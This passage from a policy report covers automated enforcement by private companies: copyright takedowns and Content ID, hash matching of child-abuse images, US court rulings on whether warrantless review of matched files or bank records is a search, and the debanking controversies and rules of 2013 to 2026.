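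The 28.4% counts questionable notices, some of which may be valid, since a notice that describes a song badly may still point to a pirate copy. The 4% is a safer figure for outright error, but probably too low. The researchers assumed that requests were valid in the 26% of cases where the material had already gone, and Google, which contributed nearly all the notices, withheld some that it had rejected. Google helped to fund the work with a gift but did not review the results before publication. In a second sample, of 1,732 requests to Google's image search, 70.2% were questionable. One person had sent more than half of those requests, and without hers the figure was 36.8%.

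The volume has since grown more than twentyfold. Google Search received over five billion requests in 2025, according to *A DMCA "Bot War"*, by the copyright news site TorrentFreak. Google removed about 54% of the addresses and blocked another 35%, which it had not yet indexed, from future results. It refused about 3%, and most of the rest were duplicates. The 3% is not comparable with the 28.4% from 2013, because it counts only the requests that Google chose to reject. Accuracy may well have improved, though, because 3.2 billion of the requests came from Link-Busters, a firm working for book publishers that concentrates on a small group of pirate libraries, where mistakes are less likely.

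### Content ID

Section 512 makes copyright owners responsible for finding infringing copies. YouTube took over that job in 2007, the year the media company Viacom sued it for $1 billion, by launching a matching system called Content ID. A 2016 study classed such filters as "DMCA Plus", meaning measures beyond what the statute requires.

A record label can give YouTube's Content ID system a song as a reference file. The software reduces the song to a fingerprint, a compact description of how the recording sounds, and compares every new upload with it. The label decides in advance what counts as a match. YouTube's *Best practices for references* lists the options, including the length of the matching passage and whether the sound, the picture or both must match. The label can also have its own staff review doubtful matches. When somebody uploads a wedding video containing a minute of the song,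 the software can claim the video and carry out the label's standing instruction without anyone at YouTube or the label seeing it. According to YouTube's *How Content ID works*, the label can choose to block the video, track its viewing figures, or run advertisements on it and take the money, sometimes sharing it with the uploader. The instruction can differ from country to country.

The uploader can object, and YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim* sets out what happens next.

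| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed | If the claimant does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Software, on the owner's instructions | None needed | The claim stands |
| Dispute | The claimant | 30 days | The claim expires |
| Appeal | The claimant | 7 days | The claim expires |
| Removal request, then counter-notice | The claimant, who must sue to keep the video down | 10 to 14 business days | YouTube restores the video |

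On YouTube, the claimant judges both the dispute and the appeal because, as YouTube correctly says, the platform does not know who has licensed what and cannot determine fair use. The uploader has to persuade an opponent until the last stage, when the claimant must take a formal legal step. By then the uploader also risks a copyright strike, a mark against the channel. If the claimant uses all the time allowed, an uploader in the right waits about eight weeks. An uploader whose video is blocked can skip the dispute and go straight to an appeal, which cuts the wait to about four weeks.

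Content ID processed 2.5 billion claims in 2025, up 14% in a year, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, which draws on YouTube's latest copyright transparency report. The claims came from 4,454 owners and made up more than 99% of all copyright actions on the site. Owners chose to take the advertising money in over 90% of cases. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million claims, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of those disputes. Of those who appealed a rejected dispute, 75% won. In 10,698 claims the owner eventually had to sue or give up, and fewer than 1% of these led to a lawsuit.

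Neither the share of YouTube's copyright claims that are disputed nor the outcome of those disputes shows how often claims are wrong. YouTube can cite the 99.5% of claims that nobody disputed, but an uploader who never expected to earn anything from a wedding video may not care who gets the advertising money. Critics can cite the two-thirds of disputes that uploaders won, but people with good cases are more likely to object, and Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* explains that a "win" can mean only that the owner let the deadline pass. The data do show that owners failed to defend about 8.7 million claims in one year.

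Uploaders object far more often when they lose the video. They contested 9.9% of the removals that owners requested through YouTube's public web form, nearly 20 times the rate for Content ID claims. Part of the gap exists because anyone can use the form, and YouTube judged that more than 6% of the requests made through it probably included a false claim of ownership.

In *Out of Tune?*, an outside test of Content ID, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand videos in private mode and compared the system's response with the copyright status of the music. Content ID flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged. The share of all claims that are wrong may differ from 45%, because it depends on how much unprotected music people upload. The researchers considered the matching technology advanced and blamed the over-enforcement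 on "copyright trolls", who claim music that is not theirs. If the wrong person has registered a song, even a correct match produces a false claim. The researchers attributed the uneven results mainly to YouTube's rules about who may use the system.

Content ID also lets a copyright owner leave a video up and collect its income. Section 512 provides for removal and restoration but has no procedure for this. Grosse Ruse-Khan, in *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online*, argues that the debate has concentrated on blocking and neglected this shift to monetisation. YouTube's contracts with some music companies can also oblige it to remove a video, or to keep it down after a counter-notice, and YouTube warns that its appeal and counter-notice procedures may then be unavailable. The statute does not prevent this, because a company that ignores a counter-notice loses only its immunity from the user's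 claims, and its terms of service can exclude most of those claims. A contract that the user has never seen can therefore remove the one route to a court that the 1998 law provided.

Some people want to make copyright filters compulsory. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objects that this would secure YouTube's dominance because no competitor could afford to match its filtering system or its payments to copyright owners. Google says it has invested hundreds of millions of dollars in YouTube's copyright tools.

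### Matching known images of abuse

Copyright owners can search for their own films, but a child in an abuse image usually cannot search for it, so most of the searching falls to the companies that store the files. American law requires these companies to report what they find to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), but it does not require them to search. If it did, courts might treat the scans as government searches, which the Fourth Amendment restricts. A company that never scans may therefore have very little to report. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, more than 2,000 companies have registered to report, but just over 300 submitted reports in 2025, and five of them sent more than 75% of the reports.

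Platforms that scan for child-abuse images rely heavily on hash matching. The best-known tool is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed in 2009 with Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College. An ordinary hash, or digital fingerprint, changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so a trivial edit would prevent a match. PhotoDNA instead converts the picture to a small black-and-white version, divides it into a grid and records how the brightness changes in each part. This produces a list of numbers that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. The software measures the distance between that list and the lists for known images, and reports a match if the distance is small enough. It cannot identify new abuse images this way, because it has nothing to compare them with.

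Hash matching depends on the quality of the list. NCMEC's analysts review each file at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share with companies. By the end of 2025 they had shared more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies that had chosen to take part. Hash matching also spares NCMEC's staff from viewing the same images repeatedly. Companies sent in 29.4 million images in 2025, and fewer than half were unique. One child's images have appeared more than 1.4 million times in 20 years.

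The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, all but about 170,000 of them from companies. NCMEC treated more than 53,000, about one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. The total is a poor measure of how much abuse takes place, as NCMEC's *Data Insights* cautions. More than 1.1 million reports came from Amazon's AI services, which had found possible abuse material in AI training data, and these reports contained nothing that could help the police find an offender or a victim. More than a tenth of company reports contained too little information for NCMEC to determine where the offence had occurred.

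Changes in the law also affect how many reports companies make. In 2024 Congress extended the duty to report to online enticement and child sex trafficking, and in 2025 reports of enticement rose by 158% and of trafficking by 323%. NCMEC attributes much of the growth to the new duty. In Europe, a privacy rule that barred companies from voluntary scanning took effect in December 2020. Reports concerning the European Union fell by about 58% until lawmakers passed a temporary exemption, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. That exemption has since expired.

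### Guessing at new ones

The strongest argument for classifiers is that they can detect new abuse images, which are not yet on any hash list. They can therefore lead the police to a child whom an abuser is still harming, whereas a hash match often turns up another copy of a picture that investigators have had for years. Google has used such a classifier since 2018.

Classifiers that scan uploads raise a large number of false alarms. If users uploaded a billion pictures a day to a service, a classifier that wrongly flagged one innocent picture in 10,000 would raise about 100,000 false alarms every day.

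Context also matters more for a new image. When a file matches the list, several trained people have already judged the picture, and the remaining doubt is mostly about how the user came to have it. Some people share a notorious image in outrage, for instance, and NCMEC classes reports of such viral material as informational rather than as referrals to the police. Whether a new picture shows a crime at all may depend on who took it and why. In 2021 Google closed the account of Mark, the San Francisco father, over photographs of his son that he had taken for a doctor. The photographs were new, so no list could have contained them. After the classifier flagged them, the only check before Google reported them was a moderator who could see the pictures but not the doctor's request.

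The police cleared Mark, but NCMEC categorizes reports by how much information the company supplied and how urgent the case is, not by whether the suspicion proved correct.

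## When courts treat a private enforcer as the state, 1974 to 2026

The San Francisco police had to get warrants to look inside Mark's account, but Google scanned the same pictures and closed the account on its own authority. American law allows this because most of the Constitution restrains only government. The Fourth Amendment bars officials from unreasonable searches and usually requires them to get a warrant. The due process clauses require the state to give notice and some kind of hearing before it takes away a person's liberty or property. Banks and platforms owe their customers neither protection unless a court finds that the company's conduct was state action, meaning that it was really the government's.

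The Supreme Court treats a private company's conduct as state action in only a few situations. The company may be doing a job that traditionally only government did, such as running a town. The government may have compelled the particular act, or encouraged it so strongly that the company had no real choice. Or officials and the company may have acted together, as when a creditor gets a sheriff to seize a debtor's goods.

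Close regulation by the state does not by itself make a private company's decisions the state's. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a Pennsylvania woman complained that her electricity company had cut her off without notice or a hearing. The company had a near-monopoly, and the state regulated it heavily and had let it reserve the right to disconnect people who did not pay. She lost because the state had permitted the disconnection but had not ordered it. Someone who loses a bank account today is in much the same position, because the law requires the bank to monitor its customers but normally leaves the decision to close an account to the bank.

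### Bank records

In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the challengers argued that a bank keeping records under Treasury rules "acts as a Government agent", in the words of the Supreme Court's summary, and so seizes its customers' records. The Court disagreed, reasoning that a bank is a party to its customers' transactions, that it takes nothing from them by keeping a copy, and that investigators still need a subpoena or similar legal process to see the records.

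The Court rejected the banks' challenge to currency transaction reports but did not decide whether the reports violated customers' rights, because the depositors who sued had not shown that they had ever made a transaction large enough to trigger one. Justice Lewis Powell, who voted with the majority, warned that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions. The suspicious activity report looks like such an extension, because it requires the bank to judge what the customer is doing.

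Two years later Powell wrote the opinion that has kept those questions out of court, *United States v. Miller* (1976). Federal agents suspected Mitch Miller of running an untaxed whiskey still, and they used defective subpoenas to get copies of his cheques and other records from two banks, which had kept them because the Bank Secrecy Act required it. The Supreme Court held that the defects did not matter because Miller had no Fourth Amendment interest in the records. It reasoned that he had voluntarily given the information to the banks and taken the risk that they would pass it on, and that the Act's record-keeping duty did not change this. The rule that people lose constitutional protection for what they reveal to a company is now called the third-party doctrine.

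Congress softened the result in the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, which generally requires the government to tell people when it obtains their bank records. The Act does not stop banks from filing the reports that other laws require. The Justice Department told Congress in 2024 that it compiles no statistics on these notices, so it is hard to tell how well the government follows the Act.

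The Court can treat private enforcement differently when the person has a privacy interest, as it did in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Federal rules required railways to test workers' blood and urine after serious accidents, and allowed them to run breath and urine tests on workers who broke certain safety rules. The Court held that even the optional tests were searches under the Fourth Amendment, because the government had overridden state laws and union contracts that stood in the way, made clear that it wanted the testing done, and given itself a right to the results. The Court still upheld the tests, finding them reasonable without a warrant.

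The government's role is larger here than in *Skinner*, because banks must monitor and report, while the railway tests were optional. If *Skinner* were the only case, a customer would have quite a strong argument that the bank's automated monitoring is a government search. But under *Miller*, customers have no privacy interest in these bank records, so examining them is not a search, whoever orders it.

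*Miller* looks weaker since the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a credit union robbery had obtained location data from Google for phones near the scene. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, held that this was a search even though the users had given the data to Google. She distinguished bank records, reasoning that location data reveal far more and that people do not really choose to share them.

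Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the outcome but not the reasoning, asked why a phone user's location is not "truly shared" with Google when a depositor's records are shared with the bank. Gorsuch has a point, because in 2026 it is about as hard to live without a bank account as without a phone, and card payments show which clinics, shops and churches a person visits. But the majority did not overrule *Miller*, so lower courts have to follow it.

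### Files that software has matched

People who store files online have a stronger privacy claim than bank customers, because most courts accept that an email or a cloud folder is private even though a company holds it. But the company scans files by choice, so courts have treated the scan as a private act. Courts disagree about whether a police officer needs a warrant to open a file the company reports.

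Whether the government needs a warrant to examine what a private party has found depends on two Supreme Court cases about parcels. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express workers opened a damaged package, found bags of white powder and called the Drug Enforcement Administration. The agent could reopen the package without a warrant because he was virtually certain to find only what the workers had already seen. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), employees of a company that received someone else's films by mistake read the explicit descriptions on the boxes and called the FBI. The FBI needed a warrant to project the films because nobody at the company had watched them.

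In the hash-matching cases, software had matched a user's file to a known illegal image, but no employee had opened the user's copy. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided the first important one, *United States v. Ackerman*, in 2016. AOL's software had stopped an email because one of its four attachments matched, and AOL forwarded it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), where an analyst opened the email and all four attachments. Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, held that NCMEC, a private nonprofit, was part of the government or at least its agent because Congress had given it law-enforcement duties and powers. Its analyst had gone beyond AOL's search by opening the email and the three attachments that AOL had not flagged. Gorsuch left open whether opening only the matching file would have been lawful.

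The Sixth Circuit held in *United States v. Miller* (2020) that a detective did not need a warrant to open two email files that Google's software had matched to known child sexual abuse images. The court applied the tests for state action and found that Google had acted privately, because federal law required it to report such images but not to search for them. It also found that the detective had learned nothing new by opening the files, since Google's staff had already viewed identical images when they built its list, and a false match was very unlikely.

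The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result in *United States v. Wilson* (2021). It held that police "exceeded the scope of the antecedent private search" by opening Wilson's images when nobody at Google had done so, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *Ninth Circuit’s Interpretation of Private Search Exception to the Fourth Amendment*. Google knew only the general category its staff had assigned to an earlier copy of the images, while the officer saw exactly what they showed. A California court had already approved the same search in a separate state prosecution of Wilson.

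In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit added an argument about ownership. Google's staff had once looked at an identical image in a stranger's file. Maher could not have objected to that because the file was not his, so the court reasoned that the government could not use it to defeat his privacy in his own copy. The court thought the match between the images might well have justified a warrant if the police had asked for one.

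Four rulings in 2026 have widened the disagreement. In January the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that police had not exceeded Snapchat's automated search when they opened a file it had flagged, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly-awaited decision, SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026). In March the Fourth Circuit required a warrant in *United States v. Lowers* (2026). Google had reported 156 files after opening 31 of them. The detective would have needed no warrant to open those 31, but the three files she opened were among the other 125.

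The Eleventh Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *United States v. Brillhart* (2026), decided on 9 July. Three weeks later, the D.C. Circuit declined to take a side in *United States v. Johnson* (2026). In that case, a detective had opened several files before a prosecutor told him to get a warrant. A magistrate judge then refused to sign one, saying the detective didn't need it.

| Court | What the software had matched | Warrant needed to open it? | What became of the evidence |
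|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth Circuit, 2016 | One of four attachments | Yes, because the analyst opened everything | A court later admitted it |
| Sixth Circuit, 2020 | Two files | No | Admitted |
| Ninth Circuit, 2021 | Four images | Yes | Excluded; federal conviction vacated |
| Second Circuit, 2024 | One file | Yes | Admitted; police acted in good faith |
| Fourth Circuit, 2026 | 156 files, 125 of them unopened | Yes | Admitted; too remote from the illegal search |
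| Eleventh Circuit, 2026 | One file | No | Admitted |
| D.C. Circuit, 2026 | About 220 files | Undecided | Admitted; police relied on a judge's advice |

The Fifth Circuit sided with the police in a 2018 case about Microsoft's scanning, so federal appeals courts are now split three to three on whether police need a warrant.

Much of the argument is about how far to trust a hash match. The Eleventh Circuit compared a hash to a compressed version of the image itself, which makes *Walter*'s film boxes a poor analogy. It also cited estimates that two different files will share a hash less than once in a billion cases. This is persuasive for exact hashes, because an officer who opens a file that is bit-for-bit identical to one a Google employee viewed can hardly discover anything the employee did not.

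Companies also use software that matches altered copies. The program in the D.C. case flags a video if any part of it resembles part of a known one, so the estimates for exact hashes do not apply to it. The D.C. judges knew of no court that had approved an inexact match. However, the Wisconsin case involved PhotoDNA, which also matches altered copies, so judges may already have approved an inexact match without noticing.

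The government has not always offered evidence on the point. In *Lowers* the prosecution waived a hearing, and its lawyer told the appeals judges that the odds of a false match were less than one in 9.2 quintillion. When asked, the lawyer conceded that no expert in the case had said so.

Even a perfect match repeats any mistake made by whoever put the original image on the list. The Fourth Circuit pointed to a case in which Facebook reported two images that did not meet the legal definition of child abuse material, and an FBI agent opened both without a warrant. Such mistakes weaken Judge Raymond Randolph's argument in *Johnson*. Randolph would have applied the 1976 bank-records case, reasoning that Google had warned its users and that storing such material, unlike producing location data, is a choice. He also compared the software to a sniffer dog. His argument assumes that the software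 has identified the file correctly. Kagan had rejected similar reasoning in *Chatrie* a month earlier: "Whether something is a search does not depend on what it finds."

Independent Women's *What Google Finds, the Government Sees* (2026), an opinion article from an advocacy group, calls for the Supreme Court to settle the question. A ruling would probably change less than the length of the opinions suggests. A match will usually justify a warrant, so a strict rule would mainly add paperwork for the police, and courts have allowed the evidence in nearly every case anyway. Suppressing evidence also helps only people the state prosecutes. Mark was never charged, so he had no evidence to suppress, and no court on either side of the split would have ordered Google to reopen his account.

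When a moderator checks a match before reporting it, the user is less likely to be falsely accused. But under this rule, the police may then look without a warrant at whatever the moderator saw, so the user also loses a constitutional protection.

### Pressure without an order

The government can also pressure a company without compelling it to act. The customer then usually sues the official, normally on free speech grounds. The Supreme Court decided two such cases in 2024.

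The National Rifle Association (NRA) sued Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator. According to its complaint, Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, and indicated that she would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. Her department also urged banks and insurers to consider the reputational risk of dealing with the NRA. Lloyd's and two other firms paid more than $13 million in total to settle with the department.

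In *NRA v. Vullo*, the justices unanimously let the case go ahead. The NRA had to allege facts that, taken together, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress its speech. Judges look at the official's words, tone and power over the company, how the company took the message, and whether the official mentioned consequences. At that stage the Court had to assume the complaint was true. In 2025 the appeals court ended the claim against Vullo, holding that she could not be personally liable because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

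In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users sought an order stopping Biden administration officials from pressing platforms to remove posts on COVID-19 and elections. They had far more documents than the NRA, including emails in which White House staff berated the companies. The Court dismissed the case six to three without deciding whether the officials had broken the law. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that each plaintiff needed to show a substantial risk that a particular platform would soon restrict their speech because of something a particular official did. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate, and had begun removing some of this material before the officials contacted them.

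The plaintiffs in *Murthy* failed largely because the companies might have done the same thing unprompted. The NRA could point to a regulator with direct power over the insurers and to signed settlements. Most people who lose an account or a post will look more like the *Murthy* plaintiffs. Keller worries about governments laundering their power through platforms, but in practice this is hard to prove. The customers whose accounts closed during the immigration crackdown, for example, would have to prove both that officials had pressed their bank and that the bank would otherwise have kept their accounts open.

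### The allegation of directed searches

A letter dated 10 August, published by the Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2026), raises this problem for banks. Wyden, a Democrat, and three House members (two Republicans and a Democrat) asked GAO to review how federal agencies examine Americans' bank records. They wrote that the FBI and FinCEN have "apparently directed" banks to help with broad searches that include customers who have done nothing suspicious, and to report the results in SARs.

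This is an allegation. The letter gives no examples, and the release from the office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, a signatory, uses the word "allegedly". The letter comes with no answer from FinCEN or the FBI, and the attached Justice Department letter is an older reply about when the government must notify people of surveillance.

Coin Center's *Congress wants answers on agency surveillance of Americans’ bank accounts* (2026) explains why it would matter whether investigators used the PATRIOT Act's name-search procedure or an informal request. Coin Center campaigns on cryptocurrency policy and supports the lawmakers seeking answers. Under the PATRIOT Act procedure, investigators must reasonably suspect each person they name, and a match gives them only a lead, not the account records. An informal request could describe a type of customer, and banks could respond with detailed suspicious activity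 reports on everyone who fits. FinCEN may legitimately tell banks which patterns suggest crime, so the dispute is about when that advice becomes an order to search.

Some earlier evidence appears in the House Judiciary Committee's *Financial Surveillance in the United States* (2024), which cites emails that an FBI official sent to banks nine days after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Republicans controlled the committee at the time. The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian outlet, quotes a House report's finding that the FBI issued "requests" without legal process, and says that investigators asked banks to search their records for terms such as "MAGA". These sources are partisan, but the emails exist and people from both parties signed the new letter.

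If GAO confirms the allegation, a bank that ran searches to the FBI's specification would look very much like an instrument of the government under *Skinner*. A depositor would still lose a Fourth Amendment claim while the 1976 *Miller* decision stands. Searches for political terms might support a free-speech claim like the NRA's, but the customer would have to know about the searches, and the law forbids the bank to reveal a SAR.

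For platforms, whose users do have privacy rights in their files, the outcome depends much more on whether the company acts by choice. Park (2025), a *Columbia Law Review* note, examines the Cooper Davis Act, a bill that would require online services to report drug crimes and forbid them from deliberately avoiding knowledge of them. Park argues that this would push companies into mass automated searches and raise new Fourth Amendment questions. Courts could then treat the scans as government searches, and prosecutors could lose the evidence. A government that wants companies to keep scanning therefore has a legal reason not to order it, which leaves wrongly accused users with fewer constitutional rights to invoke.

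## Accounts closed without explanation, 2013 to 2026

Few bank customers will ever learn of a search they could challenge in court, but they do notice when the bank closes their account. An American bank may close an account without giving a reason. Critics call this debanking, or de-risking when a bank drops a whole class of customers to reduce its legal risk.

Even a powerful customer can wait years for an explanation. In 2021 Capital One closed more than 300 accounts held by Donald Trump's businesses. One of his companies sued in 2025, alleging that the bank had acted for political reasons after the attack on the Capitol. *Capital One had 300 Trump accounts* (Sweet, 2026) reported that the bank attributed the closures to months of analysis by its anti-money-laundering staff. The bank had never given that reason publicly before, according to the Washington Examiner's *Money laundering concerns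 led to closure of Trump bank accounts*. Trump's lawyers still call the closures political. A court may eventually decide who is right, but most customers who lose an account cannot afford to pursue a case to a ruling.

### Why suspicion leads to closure

No American law requires a bank to close an account after it files a suspicious activity report. For about 25 years, though, keeping a reported customer meant more work. In October 2000 FinCEN suggested, as a rule of thumb, that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. Banks came to treat the suggestion as a duty to review the customer again after each report. On FinCEN's timeline, a bank that detects something on day 0 files by day 30, again by day 150, and then every 90 days while the activity continues, which makes four reports in the first year. The federal examiners' manual also told banks to set criteria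 for closing an account after repeated reports, and the simplest criterion was a maximum number of reports.

In the first section's invented example, the bank expected a $10,000 fine for keeping a launderer and lost $100 in profit by dropping an innocent customer. If it also carries out three follow-up reviews a year at $200 of staff time each, the reviews cost $600, more than the $100 profit, so the bank does better to close the account however small the chance of laundering. If the account earns $5,000 a year, the bank closes it only when that chance passes about 29%, compared with 33% without the reviews. The 90-day reviews can therefore decide whether a small account is closed but make little difference to a valuable one.

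In October 2025 FinCEN (2025) and the banking regulators told banks that they did not have to carry out a separate review after filing a suspicious activity report (SAR), that the 90-day cycle was optional, and that they did not have to document a decision not to file. Banks must still report suspicious activity that their ordinary monitoring finds. The guidance does not mention closing accounts, and commentators disagree about its effect. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*, the old expectation that banks would drop customers with many SARs may have left some of those customers without access to banking. On that view, the change should lead to fewer closures.

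An opinion article, American Banker's *Fincen is forcing banks to rethink some customer relationships* (2026), predicts the opposite. It argues that filing repeated SARs had protected banks that recorded a risk but kept the client anyway. Without that protection, banks would have to reduce the risk or end the relationship, starting with ordinary retail customers, who bring in little money. Its main example of a client who stayed too long is Jeffrey Epstein, whom large banks kept for years despite well-known warning signs, reportedly because he was profitable.

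The calculation above favours the first view, at least for small accounts, because the guidance makes them cheaper to keep. The guidance also doesn't support the article's claim that regulators now expect a SAR to trigger action, and the agencies say it creates no new expectations. But banks do have reason to fear keeping a suspicious customer. In June 2026 EagleBank agreed to pay about $9.7 million over fraud by favoured clients who had exploited delays in cheque processing. Prosecutors said that two senior executives had repeatedly overruled compliance staff who tried to close the accounts, according to Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026). Banks face no comparable penalty for closing an innocent customer's account, so they are still under pressure to over-enforce.

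### Who loses accounts

The customers most at risk of losing their accounts are those whose ordinary business resembles laundering and earns the bank little. Money transmitters, which send migrants' wages abroad, handle a lot of cash and often serve countries that banks consider high-risk. In 2018 GAO interviewed 12 that served Haiti, Liberia, Nepal and Somalia. De-risking had led nine of them to move money through channels outside the banking system, such as cash couriers, where banks could not monitor it.

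Charities working abroad have a milder version of the same problem. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, which represents such groups, two-thirds of American nonprofits working abroad reported trouble with banks. Delayed transfers were the most common complaint, and about 6% had lost an account. Migrants themselves may be the newest group affected, if experts are right that immigration policy led to the 20,000 closures that Berry reported. That total does not show how many of the customers were migrants.

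The best recent evidence concerns cannabis firms, which many states license although federal law still bans most of what they sell. Under FinCEN guidance from 2014, a bank that serves them must gather detailed information about each firm and file SARs on their transactions. GAO's *Banking Services* (2026) draws on focus groups and interviews with 74 banks and credit unions and with the owners and managers of 51 cannabis-related businesses. Banks that did not serve cannabis firms cited legal risk and compliance costs. The businesses described closed accounts, high fees and expensive loans, and said their employees had trouble getting personal banking services. About 1,000 banks and credit unions filed cannabis SARs in 2024, but GAO warns that some may have handled only an occasional payment or served only suppliers. GAO chose participants to cover different types and sizes of business, so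 the findings explain the problem well but cannot show how common it is.

### Choke Point and Coutts

In 2013 the Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, which investigated banks on the reasoning that a fraudulent merchant cannot take money from consumers' accounts unless a bank processes the payments. Its lawyers sent more than 50 subpoenas to banks and payment processors under a 1989 law against bank fraud. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, had published a list of "high-risk" merchants that included gun dealers, tobacco sellers and payday lenders as well as Ponzi schemes. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014, and the Justice Department declared the operation over in 2017.

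Republicans in Congress accused the government of using Operation Choke Point to deny banking services to lawful businesses it disliked. The FDIC's inspector general concluded in 2015 that the agency had played only a minor part in the operation, but found that some officials had wanted to discourage banks from dealing with payday lenders. These findings are compatible, because a bank that sees gun dealers on its regulator's list of high-risk businesses may drop them all without being ordered to.

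In Britain the issue became political in 2023, when Coutts, a private bank belonging to the partly state-owned NatWest Group, moved to close the accounts of Nigel Farage, a leading Brexit campaigner. The BBC wrongly reported that Coutts was doing so only because he had too little money there. Farage then used data protection law to obtain the bank's file on him, which included minutes in which a committee on reputational risk judged his public views to be at odds with the bank's inclusive values. NatWest's chief executive, Alison Rose, admitted that she was the BBC's source and resigned. A law firm that NatWest hired to review the case found that the decision was lawful and mainly commercial, but that the bank had also considered Farage's views.

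Without that file, the story about his wealth would probably have gone uncorrected. The case is weaker evidence that banks often drop people for their politics. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority asked banks about this that summer, and none reported closing an account mainly because of the customer's political views. The regulator said it needed to check their answers.

### New limits on regulators

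Trump's executive order of 7 August 2025, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (Federal Register, 2025), names Operation Choke Point as a cause of debanking. It defines "politicized or unlawful debanking" as restricting services because of a customer's political or religious beliefs, or lawful business that the bank disfavours for political reasons. It directs regulators to stop using "reputation risk", the danger that a customer will embarrass the bank, and to look for banks that have debanked people and fine those banks where the law allows. The order gives customers no right to sue.

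The OCC, which supervises national banks, and the FDIC turned the first part into a rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) in April and effective from 9 June. They may no longer criticise a bank over reputation risk. They also may not require or encourage a bank to drop a customer because of the customer's political, social, cultural or religious views or protected speech, or solely because the customer is in a disfavoured but lawful business. The agencies said that their reputation-risk ratings had not helped predict bank failures. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) adopted a matching rule for its 4,370 institutions, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 25 June and effective from 27 July. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Federal Reserve proposed its own rule in February.

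To prevent evasion, the rules sensibly bar examiners from using money-laundering concerns as a pretext. The OCC and FDIC will also treat a measure that cuts a whole group off from banking as possible evidence of bias, because compliance risks are unlikely to be high for every member of a group. But the rules restrict only regulators, so a bank acting on its own may still drop anyone it could drop before. Commenters asked the OCC and FDIC to make banks give customers written reasons, offer redress for errors and publish yearly figures on closures. The agencies replied that these requests were outside the scope of the rule.

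The rules also do not help most of the groups described above. Cannabis firms mostly break federal law, so their business is hardly "lawful" in the rule's sense, and immigration status is not a protected ground. The rules do not protect a money transmitter whose bank closes its account because of genuine fears about laundering.

In June 2026, news reports said that federal prosecutors in Washington had subpoenaed several of the largest banks. *DOJ subpoenas banks in widening Trump campaign against debanking* (Ni, 2026) reported that prosecutors sought records and data on closed accounts. According to Gibson Dunn, prosecutors reportedly asked for the names of people the banks had allegedly debanked and the reasons, and were considering using the 1989 law that the Justice Department had used in Choke Point. Prosecutors could therefore learn why a bank had closed an account while the account's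 owner still did not know.

The OCC published its own findings in October 2026. It said that the largest banks "have denied, debanked and discriminated against customers and lawful businesses" (quoted in Norman-Diamond and Mizell 2026, *US regulator accuses nation's largest banks of debanking customers over political views*). Mullick (2026), in *OCC says nine largest US banks engaged in debanking practices*, describes the finding more narrowly, saying nine banks had policies that restricted services because of political beliefs or lawful business. The OCC's preliminary findings, from December 2025, covered policies on industries such as oil, coal, firearms and tobacco. A policy on an industry is good evidence of how a bank treats that industry, but much weaker evidence that it closed individuals' accounts over their politics.

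Reuters found in 2025 that only 35 of 8,361 complaints to the federal consumer bureau about closed accounts used words such as "politics", "religion" or "conservative". This suggests that political closures are a small part of the problem, but the complaints don't settle the matter, because customers who never learn why their accounts were closed cannot complain about the reason.

### Britain requires reasons

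After the Coutts affair, the British government changed the law. Previously, banks could close an ordinary account with two months' notice and no explanation. They must now give at least 90 days' notice, explain the decision in enough detail for the customer to understand it, and say how to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an independent body that can order compensation.

The new rules apply only to contracts made on or after 28 April 2026, so they do not protect customers with older accounts. A bank may also close an account sooner if it reasonably believes the account is linked to serious crime, and it need not give a reason when doing so would break the law, for example by tipping off a suspect. These exceptions cover many of the cases in which a bank's software has wrongly flagged a customer, so the rules do more for customers a bank finds embarrassing or unprofitable than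 for those it wrongly suspects of money laundering.

### What an American bank may say

American banks have often not explained account closures because they feared breaking the rule against revealing a suspicious activity report (SAR). On 2 September 2026 FinCEN and four banking regulators addressed that fear in a joint statement, published by NCUA (2026). The rule covers "any information that would reveal the existence of a SAR", but FinCEN's regulation excludes the underlying facts, transactions and documents. A bank may therefore discuss dates, amounts and parties with the customer.

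The office worker from the second section, whose three cash deposits looked like structuring, shows where the line falls.

| What the bank might do | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Ask where the cash came from and what it was for | Yes |
| List the three deposits and explain why they caused concern | Yes |
| Give notice that it is closing the account over suspicious activity | Yes |
| Confirm that it has filed a SAR | No |
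| Confirm that it has not filed one | No |

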